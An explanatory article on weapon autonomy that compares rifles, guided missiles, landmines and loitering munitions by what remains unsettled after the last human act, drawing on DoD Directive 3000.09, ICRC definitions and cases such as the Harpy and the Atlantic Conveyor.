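# How much a weapon may decide for itself: rifles, guided missiles and autonomous weapons compared

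## What happens between the decision to attack and the hit?

An autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Most weapons do not select their own targets. A rifle bullet flies where the barrel pointed when the soldier pulled the trigger. A guided missile corrects its own path, but usually towards a target that a person picked before launch.

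Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. The computer-controlled guns and interceptors that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles date to the 1980s, and at least 30 countries have deployed them, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. States have discussed the subject since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, but they have not agreed on binding rules.

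### The steps of an attack

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list began with a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

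The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes each step. Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Fixing means positively identifying it and locating it precisely enough to strike. Tracking means keeping sensors on it, and if operators lose the track, they may have to fix or even find it again. The target step includes most of the deliberation and can take the longest. Staff check the object against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a weapon and obtain approval. In the engage step, they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the operator, who attacks. Assessing means finding out whether the strike worked. The steps can overlap. For example, an armed drone that spots a target with its own camera may find and fix it almost at once.

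Comparing weapons requires dividing the chain into slightly smaller steps, so that selecting a target is separate from deciding to use force on it, and firing is separate from guiding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses a similar grouping. The ICRC (2016) called selecting targets (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them) and attacking them the "critical functions" of a weapon.

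Imagine one target, an enemy radar truck parked at the edge of a wood, and three ways to attack it.

A soldier with a heavy rifle does nearly everything. The soldier sees the truck, recognises it as the enemy's, keeps it in the sight, picks it over the van parked next to it, judges that shooting is lawful and pulls the trigger. The bullet cannot sense the target or steer towards it. Finding the target is part of the soldier's job, so the U.S. Army's rifle manual, *TC 3-22.9* (2017), covers target acquisition in its chapter on employing the rifle.

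A missile crew also finds, identifies and picks the truck, perhaps with a radar or camera that draws their attention to it. After launch, the missile's seeker, the sensor that finds the target and measures its direction, takes over the tracking. The missile's computer uses the seeker's measurements to steer. Guidance methods vary, and some need the operator's help until impact. Boulanin gives the example of the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile. Its control system works out the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target that someone has already chosen, then tracks that target until it can attack.

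The third weapon is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can wait or search over an area before it strikes. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar emitters. Suppose a commander believes enemy radars are operating somewhere in the valley and launches a Harpy with a set search area and time limit. Nobody on the commander's side has seen the truck. The drone circles until its receiver picks up a signal that matches a stored pattern, and then it dives.

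| Step | Rifle | Guided missile, locked on before launch | Autonomous loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Soldier | Crew, with sensors | Munition, within an area that a person set |
| Identify | Soldier | Crew | Munition, by matching a stored pattern |
| Track | Soldier | Crew, then seeker | Munition |
| Select | Soldier | Crew | Munition |
| Decide to use force | Soldier, under orders | Crew, under orders | Commander, in advance, for a kind of target |
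| Fire | Soldier | Crew | Commander launches; a sensor match sets off the strike |
| Guide | Nobody | Seeker and flight computer | Munition |
| Assess | People | People | People |

The "decide" row has a human in every column. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to describing autonomous weapons as making a "decision", because a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The humans differ in how much they know when they decide. The soldier and the missile crew decided to attack a specific truck, while the commander decided to attack radars in a valley.

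### Sensors and target profiles

Boulanin breaks any autonomous function into the capabilities to sense, decide and act. A sensor measures something physical, such as heat, light, movement, weight, sound or a radio signal. Software then interprets the measurement and picks a response, and motors, fins or an explosive charge carry it out.

A weapon that selects its own targets acts when its sensor readings match a target profile, the stored pattern of readings that it treats as a target. The ICRC's examples include the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. A profile can also describe people, for instance by how they move. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the campaign group Article 36, proposes the concept as a building block for defining these weapons, because they may have little in common physically while the process inside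 them is the same.

A target profile describes a type of object, so anything that fits it counts as a target. In a 2021 speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, gave the example of civilian buses shaped much like soldiers' transport vehicles. An unsupervised weapon with a profile of those vehicles could start striking buses across a wide area.

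### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers often sort machines by how sophisticated the "decide" part is. An automatic machine has one trigger and one response. A landmine, for example, explodes if the weight on it falls between two limits. An automated machine follows a longer set of fixed rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous machine chooses its actions in surroundings that nobody specified in advance, by comparing how well each possible action would serve its goal. The Meteor's route-finding works this way. Boulanin points out that even such a system does only what its programming provides for, however complex the programming.

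Experts disagree about where the borders lie, especially the one between automated and autonomous. Some regard autonomous systems as more complex automated systems. Andrew Williams, whose account Boulanin cites, requires that an autonomous system be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, report a usage that reserves "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn, and add that many real machines fall somewhere in between. Under that usage, a drone that only compares signals with a stored list would not be autonomous, no matter how many radars it found unaided.

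This ladder also does not match well with how governments and lawyers classify weapons. Landmines are on the bottom rung, but the ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The Meteor missile is near the top, even though a person chooses its target.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another way to classify weapons is by the human's role while they operate. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, so the drone in the valley would send back a picture of the truck and wait for an answer. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless the person watching stops it, so the drone would begin its attack while an operator watched, ready to abort. With a human out of the loop, the weapon proceeds and nobody can intervene, so the drone would dive at the truck without waiting for approval.

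The same hardware can work in more than one of these ways. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can run a whole mission by themselves. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives this example and concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, treats the human in the loop as current practice but looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

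### The two definitions in widest use

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can override the weapon.

By contrast, the department intends semi-autonomous weapon systems to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. These weapons may acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator still chooses the targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. So the missile fired at the radar truck is semi-autonomous, while the drone sent to look for radars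 of a certain type is autonomous. The directive does not apply to mines or to unguided munitions such as rifle bullets.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No updated version appears to be public as of early December.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when information from its surroundings matches a generalised target profile. The ICRC says the user therefore "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise time or place of the strike. The two definitions lead to the same answers for the radar truck, since the ICRC does not count a missile as autonomous if it only locks on to a target defined beforehand. They differ on mines, which the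 ICRC includes. Other definitions exist, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would extend the term to software that picks targets for other weapons.

Artificial intelligence is not part of either definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on the weapon's sophistication. The ICRC states that an autonomous weapon may use AI but need not. The use of AI is therefore a poor test of autonomy. A missile with a machine-learning seeker is still semi-autonomous in American terms if the crew chose its target, and a pressure mine with no computer meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

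### Autonomy belongs to functions

Boulanin considers "autonomous" imprecise, "if not meaningless", as a description of a whole system, and asks instead which tasks the machine performs alone. He sorts these tasks into five areas: moving, looking after its own condition (fuel, faults, repairs), working with other machines or people, gathering battlefield intelligence, and using force. A drone can take off, avoid collisions and fly home when the radio link fails, all without help, while a person on the ground chooses everything it shoots at. Such a drone has a great deal of autonomy but is not an autonomous weapon. Anews made the same distinction for general readers in a November 2026 explainer on "killer robots".

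Firlej and Taeihagh use a shorter list of functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and compare two nearly opposite weapons. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and in some cases navigates, but it does not do its own targeting. The Samsung SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, does its own targeting with motion detectors, but it cannot move and reportedly needs human authorisation before firing at a person.

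## What is still undecided once a weapon has been fired or activated?

A list of functions shows who performs each task, but not how much is still undecided when people stop acting. In the radar-truck example, the missile and the drone both track and steer by themselves, but the missile does so for a minute or two towards one truck, and the drone for hours over a whole valley. One way to compare them is to list what could still turn out differently after the last human act, which is the final thing a person does before the weapon strikes, such as pulling a trigger, launching a missile or activating a drone.

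### Degrees of freedom

In mechanics, the degrees of freedom of a system are the independent quantities that fix its position completely. A train on a track has one, its distance along the line, while a rigid object moving through space has six: three for its location and three for its orientation.

Applied to weapons, the phrase is a borrowing and not an official military term. A weapon's degrees of freedom are the features of an attack that are still unsettled after the last human act:

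- which object the weapon hits
- where it hits
- when it hits
- whether it strikes at all
- what path it takes
- how many times it strikes

| Feature | Rifle bullet | Missile locked on before launch | Landmine | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object | Settled: the soldier aimed at it | Settled: the crew chose it | Open: whoever or whatever sets it off | Open: anything that matches the target profile |
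| Where | Settled: along the line of fire | Open, as far as the target can move before impact | Settled: where the mine lies | Open, within the search area |
| When | Settled, to within a second or so | Nearly settled: the flight takes seconds or minutes | Open, sometimes for years | Open, until the fuel or the time limit runs out |
| Whether to strike | Settled | Settled, unless the seeker loses the target | Open: perhaps nobody comes | Open: perhaps nothing matches |
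| Path | Settled by the aim and by physics | Open | None | Open |
| Number of strikes | One | One | One at most | One at most, if the drone explodes on its target |

The table assumes that nobody intervenes later, but with some weapons operators can. They can give the Block IV Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, a new target in flight through a communications link, according to Scharre and Horowitz (2015) in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. They add that such links are very recent, and that projectiles have been "fire and forget" since the sling and stone. Being unable to call a weapon back is therefore no sign of autonomy.

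How much each open feature can vary matters at least as much as how many are open. The missile has two open features (where and path) and the landmine has three (which object, when and whether), so their counts are similar. But the missile's "where" may cover a few hundred metres of road, while the mine's "when" may span thirty years.

The features also depend on one another. Once the crew has locked the missile on to a truck, the truck's movements largely determine where and when the missile hits. With the drone, the place and time of the strike depend on which radar its receiver happens to pick up. "Which object" is therefore the most important row in the table, because the object usually determines several of the other features.

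All four weapons in the table can strike only once, so the number of strikes is the easiest row to overlook. But a ship's defensive gun can fire at one incoming missile after another, and the crew that switches it on does not know how many times it will fire. In the ICRC's view, each time such a weapon selects and engages an object, it carries out a separate attack, and every one of these attacks begins when a person activates the weapon. Activation is the last point at which a person can judge whether a strike would be lawful, so the commander has to consider every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period in which the weapon will operate.

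### Freedom of path and freedom of target

A weapon can have a lot of freedom to choose its path but none to choose its target. A missile may swerve round a hill, dodge defensive fire and follow a truck that turns off the road, while the crew still knows which truck it is supposed to hit. Scharre and Horowitz point out that engineers could make such a missile better at avoiding threats or changing its route without affecting human control over the choice of target. A landmine is the opposite case, because it stays where it was laid but nobody knows who will step on it.

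The usual vocabulary does not separate a weapon's freedom to move from its freedom to choose what to move towards. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, calls the "amount of freedom of manoeuvre" delegated to a weapon the crucial distinction. Saxon's example of the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, suggests that this means freedom to move towards one object instead of another. The last human decision is to launch the Harpy, "rather than a targeting judgment". If the phrase meant only movement, an agile anti-aircraft missile would have more autonomy than a slow drone circling over a valley.

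The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, gave Saxon a different account in 2015, saying that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets and that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. Saxon also quotes the company's promotional material, in which the Harpy "operates autonomously" and loiters for many hours, attacking radars as it detects them. The "searching drone" column in the table follows the promotional material. If an operator instead approves each radar, the last human act comes just before the dive, and the target is settled by then.

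Even some weapons that US policy does not regard as autonomous leave open which target they will hit. The sensor fuzed weapon is an American bomb that releases smaller munitions, each with its own seeker, over a group of tanks. The pilot chooses the group, but not which munition will hit which tank. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the pilot has still selected the target, because the department treats a particular formation as a specific target group. This seems reasonable as long as the group contains only tanks. If a farmer's fuel lorry is parked among them, the pilot's choice of the formation does not settle whether a munition will hit the lorry.

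At the other extreme, an order can specify an area but no particular target. The Cipher Brief's column *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* gives the example of telling an autonomous system to identify and destroy targets in a defined area. The column limits such orders to intense fighting between comparable armies with no civilians present. The commander sets the boundaries of the area, but which objects are attacked depends entirely on the machine and what happens to be there.

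### Chance and choice

A bullet may also hit something the soldier did not choose. A gust of wind can push it off course, or somebody can step into its path. This happens by chance, because a bullet has no mechanism for selecting a target.

One way to tell chance from choice is to imagine swapping the object after the last human act. If a civilian van of the same size replaced the radar truck just after the soldier fired, the bullet would hit the van, because no part of the bullet responds to the difference. If the van replaced the truck beneath the drone, the drone would fly on, because a van does not emit a radar signal. A machine "chooses" only in the sense that the properties its sensor measures affect whether it strikes an object. This does not require intention or any understanding of what a truck is.

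The locked-on missile also responds to differences between objects, since its seeker has to separate the truck from the trees behind it and from other vehicles on the road. But the crew has already chosen the truck, and the result can be judged against that choice. The missile has missed if it hits the van, whereas the drone has worked as designed even if it hits a different enemy radar from the one the commander would have preferred.

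Discretion is only the part of a weapon's degrees of freedom that the weapon is permitted to settle by itself. The wind's effect on a bullet is not discretion, because nobody delegated it. Where the missile hits is only partly discretion, because the truck's driver settles much of it by driving away. Which object the drone attacks is mostly discretion, though chance also plays a part because the environment determines which objects turn up under the drone. The target profile then determines which of them it attacks.

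A bystander's death is equally bad whether it results from chance or from the weapon's target profile, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better ammunition and a steadier rifle reduce the effect of chance, but they don't fix a target profile that fits too many things.

### A worked example

How much do these freedoms amount to in practice? The figures below are invented for illustration and do not describe any particular weapon.

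When a soldier fires at a person walking 600 metres away, the bullet takes about 0.9 seconds to arrive, and the person moves about 1.3 metres in that time. That is enough to make the bullet miss, but rarely enough for someone else to have taken their place, since the person must still be within a circle of about 5 square metres.

A crew fires a missile at an enemy ship 100 km away. The missile flies at 250 metres per second, so it takes 400 seconds to arrive. A ship moving at 30 knots can travel about 6.2 km in any direction in that time, so by the time the missile arrives, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 120 square km.

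A commander sends a drone to search the same sea for enemy ships of a certain type. It flies 750 km in 5 hours, at 150 km/h, and its sensor covers a strip 2 km wide. If it never covers the same water twice, it searches 1,500 square km.

Finally, suppose that there is on average one object in every 100 square km that the sensor could mistake for the right kind of ship. There would then be an average of 1.2 of these look-alikes in the missile's circle and 15 in the drone's search area.

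| | Rifle bullet | Missile | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time after the last human act | 0.9 seconds | 400 seconds | Up to 5 hours |
| Area where the strike could fall | About 5 square metres | About 120 square km | 1,500 square km |
| Expected look-alikes | Practically none | 1.2 | 15 |
| Object chosen beforehand | One person | One ship | None |

The drone's area is about twelve times the size of the missile's, but the bottom row shows that the two differ in more than size. The missile's 120 square km represent uncertainty about the position of one ship that somebody has chosen, and a hit on any other ship is an error. Nobody has chosen a ship in the drone's 1,500 square km, and the commander may not know whether the area contains ten enemy ships or none.

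The two areas also grow differently. The missile's circle grows with the square of the flight time, so a missile twice as fast would cut it to a quarter, about 30 square km, with an average of 0.3 look-alikes inside. Better information also shrinks it, since a crew that knows the ship is heading steadily north can ignore most of the circle. When the missile's seeker switches on, it covers only part of the circle, called the acquisition basket, and the crew tries to arrange for the right ship to be the only one inside. The drone, by contrast, is designed to search its area, which grows in proportion to its endurance. A drone that could search for 10 hours would be a better drone, although it would have 30 look-alikes to pass over instead of 15.

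The drone would encounter one of the 15 look-alikes roughly every 20 minutes. To avoid a wrong strike over the full five hours, its software would have to reject all 15. Whether it could do so depends on how well it can recognise ships.

Area alone does not distinguish the two weapons, though. If the missile crew relied on a position that was already half an hour old at launch, the ship could be up to 34 km from that position when the missile arrived. The possible area would then be about 3,600 square km, more than twice the drone's, and would contain 36 look-alikes. The crew has still chosen one ship, but the missile could hit one of the other 36 if its seeker finds that one first. Choosing a particular target makes a difference only if the crew also knows roughly where it is.

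Scharre and Horowitz argue that a guided munition fired with no target in its field of view will probably run out of fuel without hitting anything, because it cannot search a wide area. It is therefore useful only if the crew knows of a specific target. They compare two weapons that destroy radars. The HARM, an American missile with a range of 90 km and a top speed of over 1,200 km/h, stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition with a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h, can fly for at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long. A loitering munition's sensor and software need not be more sophisticated than a homing missile's, but its hours of flight make it worth launching before anyone has found a radar.

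The United States also had a loitering anti-ship missile, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, in the 1980s and removed it from service in the 1990s. In a paper for the CCW talks, the ICRC (2019) said that, in general, the target, time and place of an attack become more uncertain as a weapon gains freedom of action in time and space. A complex task or environment has the same effect.

### Landmines

The worked example leaves out landmines, for which area is a poor measure of what is still undecided. A pressure mine's trigger covers well under a square metre, but when it will explode and who will set it off remain open. Whoever laid the mine cannot know whether the passing person who sets it off will be a soldier or a civilian, as Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told AFP (2026). Civilians made up 84% of casualties from mines and explosive remnants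 of war in 2023, according to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025).

Not everybody agrees with the ICRC that mines are autonomous weapons. In *An Ethical Mine Field?*, Sauer (2024), a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, argues that an anti-personnel mine with a tripwire has only two states, on and off. It does not select targets, so it is not autonomous in that respect. Sauer does find autonomy, "albeit crude", in anti-tank mines that use sensors to tell vehicles apart.

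The swapping test supports Sauer on the tripwire, because the mine explodes just the same if a child replaces the soldier. But the ICRC is also right that the user has not chosen the victim. The ICRC's definition depends on what the user leaves unsettled, whereas Sauer looks at what the mechanism does. In the terms used here, a tripwire mine has large degrees of freedom, because the user leaves a great deal unsettled, but hardly any discretion, because the mechanism does almost nothing and the victim's footsteps settle who dies, where along the wire and when.

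A simple device can leave as much undecided after activation as a sophisticated one. Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity and its relationship to a human controller as separate dimensions. They observe that a mine and a toaster both work by simple mechanical switches with no human in the loop, yet their risks are radically different.

Scharre and Horowitz nevertheless see reasons why discussions of autonomous weapons usually leave mines out. Mines are simple and therefore predictable, they don't move, and the person who lays them usually knows where they are. This argument has a weakness, which they partly concede in a footnote, because control over a mine also depends on keeping accurate records and holding the ground where it lies. An army that retreats and loses its maps no longer knows where its mines are.

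An encapsulated torpedo mine lies under water until a passing ship activates it, then opens and releases a torpedo that homes in on a target. Scharre and Horowitz consider it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine. In 2015 they listed one model, the PMK-2, as in service with Russia and China. The trigger need not be more sophisticated than that of a mine that simply explodes, but the torpedo can travel to its target, so the location of the strike is less settled in advance.

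For more than a century, governments have been restricting what mines leave undecided. A 1907 convention required naval contact mines to become harmless if their users lost control of them, which limits when they can explode. A 1996 protocol to the CCW added fences and monitoring for landmines, to limit which people or objects could set them off by keeping civilians away, and limits on how long the mines could stay active. Most states decided this was not enough for mines that a person can set off, and banned them in 1997. Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* presents the same choice for all weapons that their victims activate, whether landmines or more advanced automated systems. Either the trigger must not respond to civilians, or civilians must never come near the weapon.

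A better trigger can make an anti-tank mine more selective. The German PARM, a 1980s design, stands beside a road and fires an armour-piercing warhead into the side of a passing tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the road. A car can drive over the cable safely, but a tank squeezes it enough to reduce the light inside, which triggers the mine. Sauer warns that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in a tyre might also set off the mine by pressing hard enough on one spot.

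Sauer then imagines a modern PARM with a camera, a microphone and machine-learning software. It would fire only at something that weighs as much as a battle tank and looks, sounds and gives off heat like a Russian T-72. It would be far more sophisticated than the old mine, and far fewer objects could set it off. Its operators could switch it off by radio, so they could still decide "when" and "whether" after laying it. If engineers put the same camera and software into a drone and sent it to search 1,500 square km, the device would be no more intelligent, but "where" would be undecided again.

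## How much does a guided missile decide for itself?

Guidance reduces the role of chance in where a weapon lands. In the Second World War, half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany fell more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets, so up to 1,000 bombers flew together to hit one target, according to Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average, at any range. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that guidance has given people more control over the use of force, because a crew can now aim at a single building instead of having to bomb a whole city.

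Every guided weapon relies on a feedback loop. It measures the difference between where it is heading and where it should be heading, moves its fins to reduce this error, and measures again. The weapon needs something to steer towards, and the types of guidance differ mainly in who or what supplies it.

| Type of guidance | What the loop corrects | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operator guides it throughout | Drift away from the operator's aim | The operator, who can still change it in flight |
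| Homing on a laser spot | Drift away from the spot | Whoever points the laser |
| Flying to fixed coordinates | Wind, and errors in release | Planners, who chose a place |
| Locked on before launch | Wind, errors in aim and the target's movements | The crew, who knew what the seeker was tracking |
| Locked on after launch | The same, plus errors in the target's expected position | The crew, but the seeker has to find it |
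| Searching an area for a type of target | The same, once the seeker has found something | Nobody: a person chose only the type and the area |

### From the operator's hand to the seeker

The operator of a wire-guided anti-tank missile watches the target through a sight while corrections travel down a thin wire to the missile. If the target turns out to be an ambulance, the operator can steer the missile into the ground. The operator can intervene until just before impact, so almost nothing is left for the missile to decide.

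A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of reflected light. A pilot or a soldier on the ground points the laser at the target, say a truck, and the bomb detects the light but not the truck. If the beam slips onto a van next to the truck, the bomb hits the van. According to Boulanin, some radar-guided missiles work in much the same way, following radar waves that a dish on the ground bounces off the target. The Department of Defense regards laser-guided and wire-guided munitions as manually guided and leaves them out of its directive on autonomous weapons.

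Some guided weapons steer towards a set of coordinates. Satellite signals, lasers and gyroscopes can bring American guided munitions to within about three metres of the aim point, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Precision-Guided Munitions* (2021). But a bomb guided only by satellite will still fly to that point if the radar truck it was meant to hit has left and a school bus has taken its place. This matters little when the target is a bridge but more when the target can move, especially since some cruise missiles fly for several hours. Scharre and Horowitz note that the people who launch these missiles may have no live view of the target just before impact, and rely on the type of target and the likelihood of civilians being nearby.

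A seeker lets a missile steer towards an object. Passive seekers pick up heat, noise or radio signals that the target gives off, while active seekers send out their own signals, usually radar, and pick up the reflections. Boulanin reports that active seekers are more accurate, but often have a shorter range and are easier to detect. When a missile locks on before launch, the crew can check which object the seeker is tracking. The main danger is that the seeker will switch to something else. Aircraft and ships try to cause this by releasing flares, which imitate a hot engine, and chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that reflects radar. A pilot can also hand over to the seeker during the flight, as some Ukrainian drone operators do in case they lose the radio link.

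The target is often too far away at launch for the seeker to detect. One of the earliest homing weapons, the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz argue that crews used it much like an unguided projectile, because they found an enemy ship, aimed at it and fired, and the microphones only corrected the aim.

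Scharre and Horowitz give a modern example, a missile fired at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot never sees the other aircraft, even as a picture on a screen. A computer displays a radar contact, and the pilot decides whether to attack based on the contact's height, speed and electronic identification signals, and on the general situation. If the missile locks on after launch, it carries no data about that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters, which might include aircraft other than the one the pilot chose.

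Manufacturers and engineers may call such a missile "autonomous", but Boulanin warns that in missile terminology the word means only that the missile finds its assigned target without help, which is a much weaker claim than the one diplomats argue about.

### The acquisition basket

The acquisition basket connects the pilot's choice to the missile's description. It is the area within which the seeker, once switched on, can find and lock on to an object. If only the chosen aircraft is in the basket, the missile can hardly hit another. If an airliner is also in the basket, the outcome depends on how well the seeker can tell the two apart.

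The Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles, including those that lock on after launch, as semi-autonomous on this basis. The directive requires tactics, techniques and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only targets an operator has selected. In practice, crews fire at a specific target in a specific direction, and the seeker searches a limited area for a limited time.

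In the earlier worked example, the enemy ship could be anywhere in a circle of 120 square km, or 30 square km if the missile flew twice as fast. A patrol aircraft that kept reporting the ship's position might reduce this to 5 square km. If the basket is just large enough to cover the possible positions, and look-alikes are scattered at random, the chance that the chosen target is alone in it is e^(−n), where *n* is the average number of look-alikes in a basket of that size.

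| Size of the basket | Open ocean (one look-alike per 1,000 square km) | Moderate traffic (one per 100) | Busy strait (one per 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 square km | 89% | 30% | Practically zero |
| 30 square km | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 5 square km | Over 99% | 95% | 61% |

The seeker is the same in every cell of the table, so the differences come from the missile's speed, the crew's information and the traffic. A crew that fires on fresh information in the open ocean has practically decided which ship the missile will hit, but if the same crew fires on an old report in a busy strait, it has little control over which ship is hit, even though it has a particular one in mind.

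A better seeker also helps, because fewer ships can be confused with the target. If it could rule out nine in ten look-alikes, a missile in moderate traffic would do as well as a cruder one in the open ocean. Scharre and Horowitz expect that some weapons may eventually recognise one particular tank or ship by its unique signature. Such a missile could search a large area and still hit only the object a person chose.

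The directive does not set a minimum probability. To "maximize" it means to make it as high as circumstances allow, and in a busy strait it may still be low. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply and may forbid the shot, but the label "semi-autonomous" does not itself guarantee that the missile will hit what the crew selected. The label depends on how the department intends crews to use the weapon, so you can't determine it by examining the missile alone.

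Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. This test is easy to apply, but it leaves out how much the person's choice constrains what happens next. If a crew picks a ship from a report half an hour old and then fires, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous even though it may sink something else.

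### The loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers HMS *Hermes* and HMS *Invincible*. The missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the British forces. Twelve people on board died, and the ship later sank.

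A year later, a member of Parliament asked whether the British defences had deflected missiles aimed at *Hermes*. The minister answered that the ships had taken standard protective measures, including firing chaff (Hansard, 1983). According to the minister, the missiles then failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was at the edge of their search area.

According to a reconstruction in *Atlantic Conveyor*, an unofficial online history, the missiles first headed for a false target near the frigate HMS *Ambuscade* and, after passing it, appeared to search for another. *Hermes* was ahead of them, bow-on, and the *Atlantic Conveyor* was turning almost side-on, so the container ship probably gave the larger radar reflection. This is an inference from the ships' positions, since nobody could observe what the seekers detected, but it is consistent with the minister's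 account.

The Argentine pilots fired at a group of enemy ships without picking out the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, and the missiles' seekers locked on to something large that reflected radar. The ship was helping the British war effort, so this was clearly not an attack on uninvolved civilians, but its cargo was not the reason the missiles struck it. A seeker that responded only to the radar reflection would have responded in much the same way to a hospital ship of the same size in the same place.

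The attack also shows that the enemy can change what is in the basket. Even if the crew has done everything possible to ensure that the seeker finds only the chosen ship, that ship will try to divert the missile, for example with a decoy. If the decoy works, the missile may fall harmlessly into the sea or continue towards whatever lies beyond.

### Why a formation counts and a model does not

Under today's American definitions, the Argentine attack would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the Department of Defense gives a "particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group.

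A formation of tanks also counts as a group, unlike a model of tank, because it is a set of objects in a certain place at a certain time. Somebody has detected it, and a commander can ask how many tanks it contains, whether any have surrendered and what is parked beside them. A model is only a description, so it also fits tanks that nobody has detected, including those in a repair yard next to a hospital, and perhaps some that belong to an ally. If choosing a model counted as choosing a target, a commander who sent a drone to look for a certain type of radar would have "selected" every such radar in the valley. Hardly any weapon would then count as autonomous, because nearly all attack types of object that a person specified.

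The 2023 directive introduced this definition. The 2012 version used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the revised text, that this caused considerable confusion. He regards the new definition as the most significant clarification in the 2023 directive because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

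A group can also be small enough that its boundaries are fairly obvious. The American CBU-105 bomb, a version of the sensor fuzed weapon, releases 40 small submunitions that each search for an armoured vehicle. Work says one bomb can cover an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or roughly 460 by 150 metres. The pilot therefore knows which few hectares the submunitions will fall on and has a reason for attacking that area.

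Groups of targets do not always stay together, however. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then search for them one by one. Just Security says such a search would arguably break the link with the commander's original judgement.

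A tank moving at 40 km/h covers about 13 km in 20 minutes, so the scattered tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 500 square km. A drone searching that circle cannot distinguish tanks from the original formation from others of the same model unless somebody tracked them. It can only check whether a tank is the right model. Its target is now any tank of that model rather than the original formation, although nobody has changed the drone or its orders.

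### Known radars and unknown radars

Crews fire the American HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, at a radar they already know about. During a flight of only a few minutes, its seeker corrects the missile's course towards that radar rather than searching for an unknown one. A second radar transmitting nearby might draw the missile away, but that would be an error.

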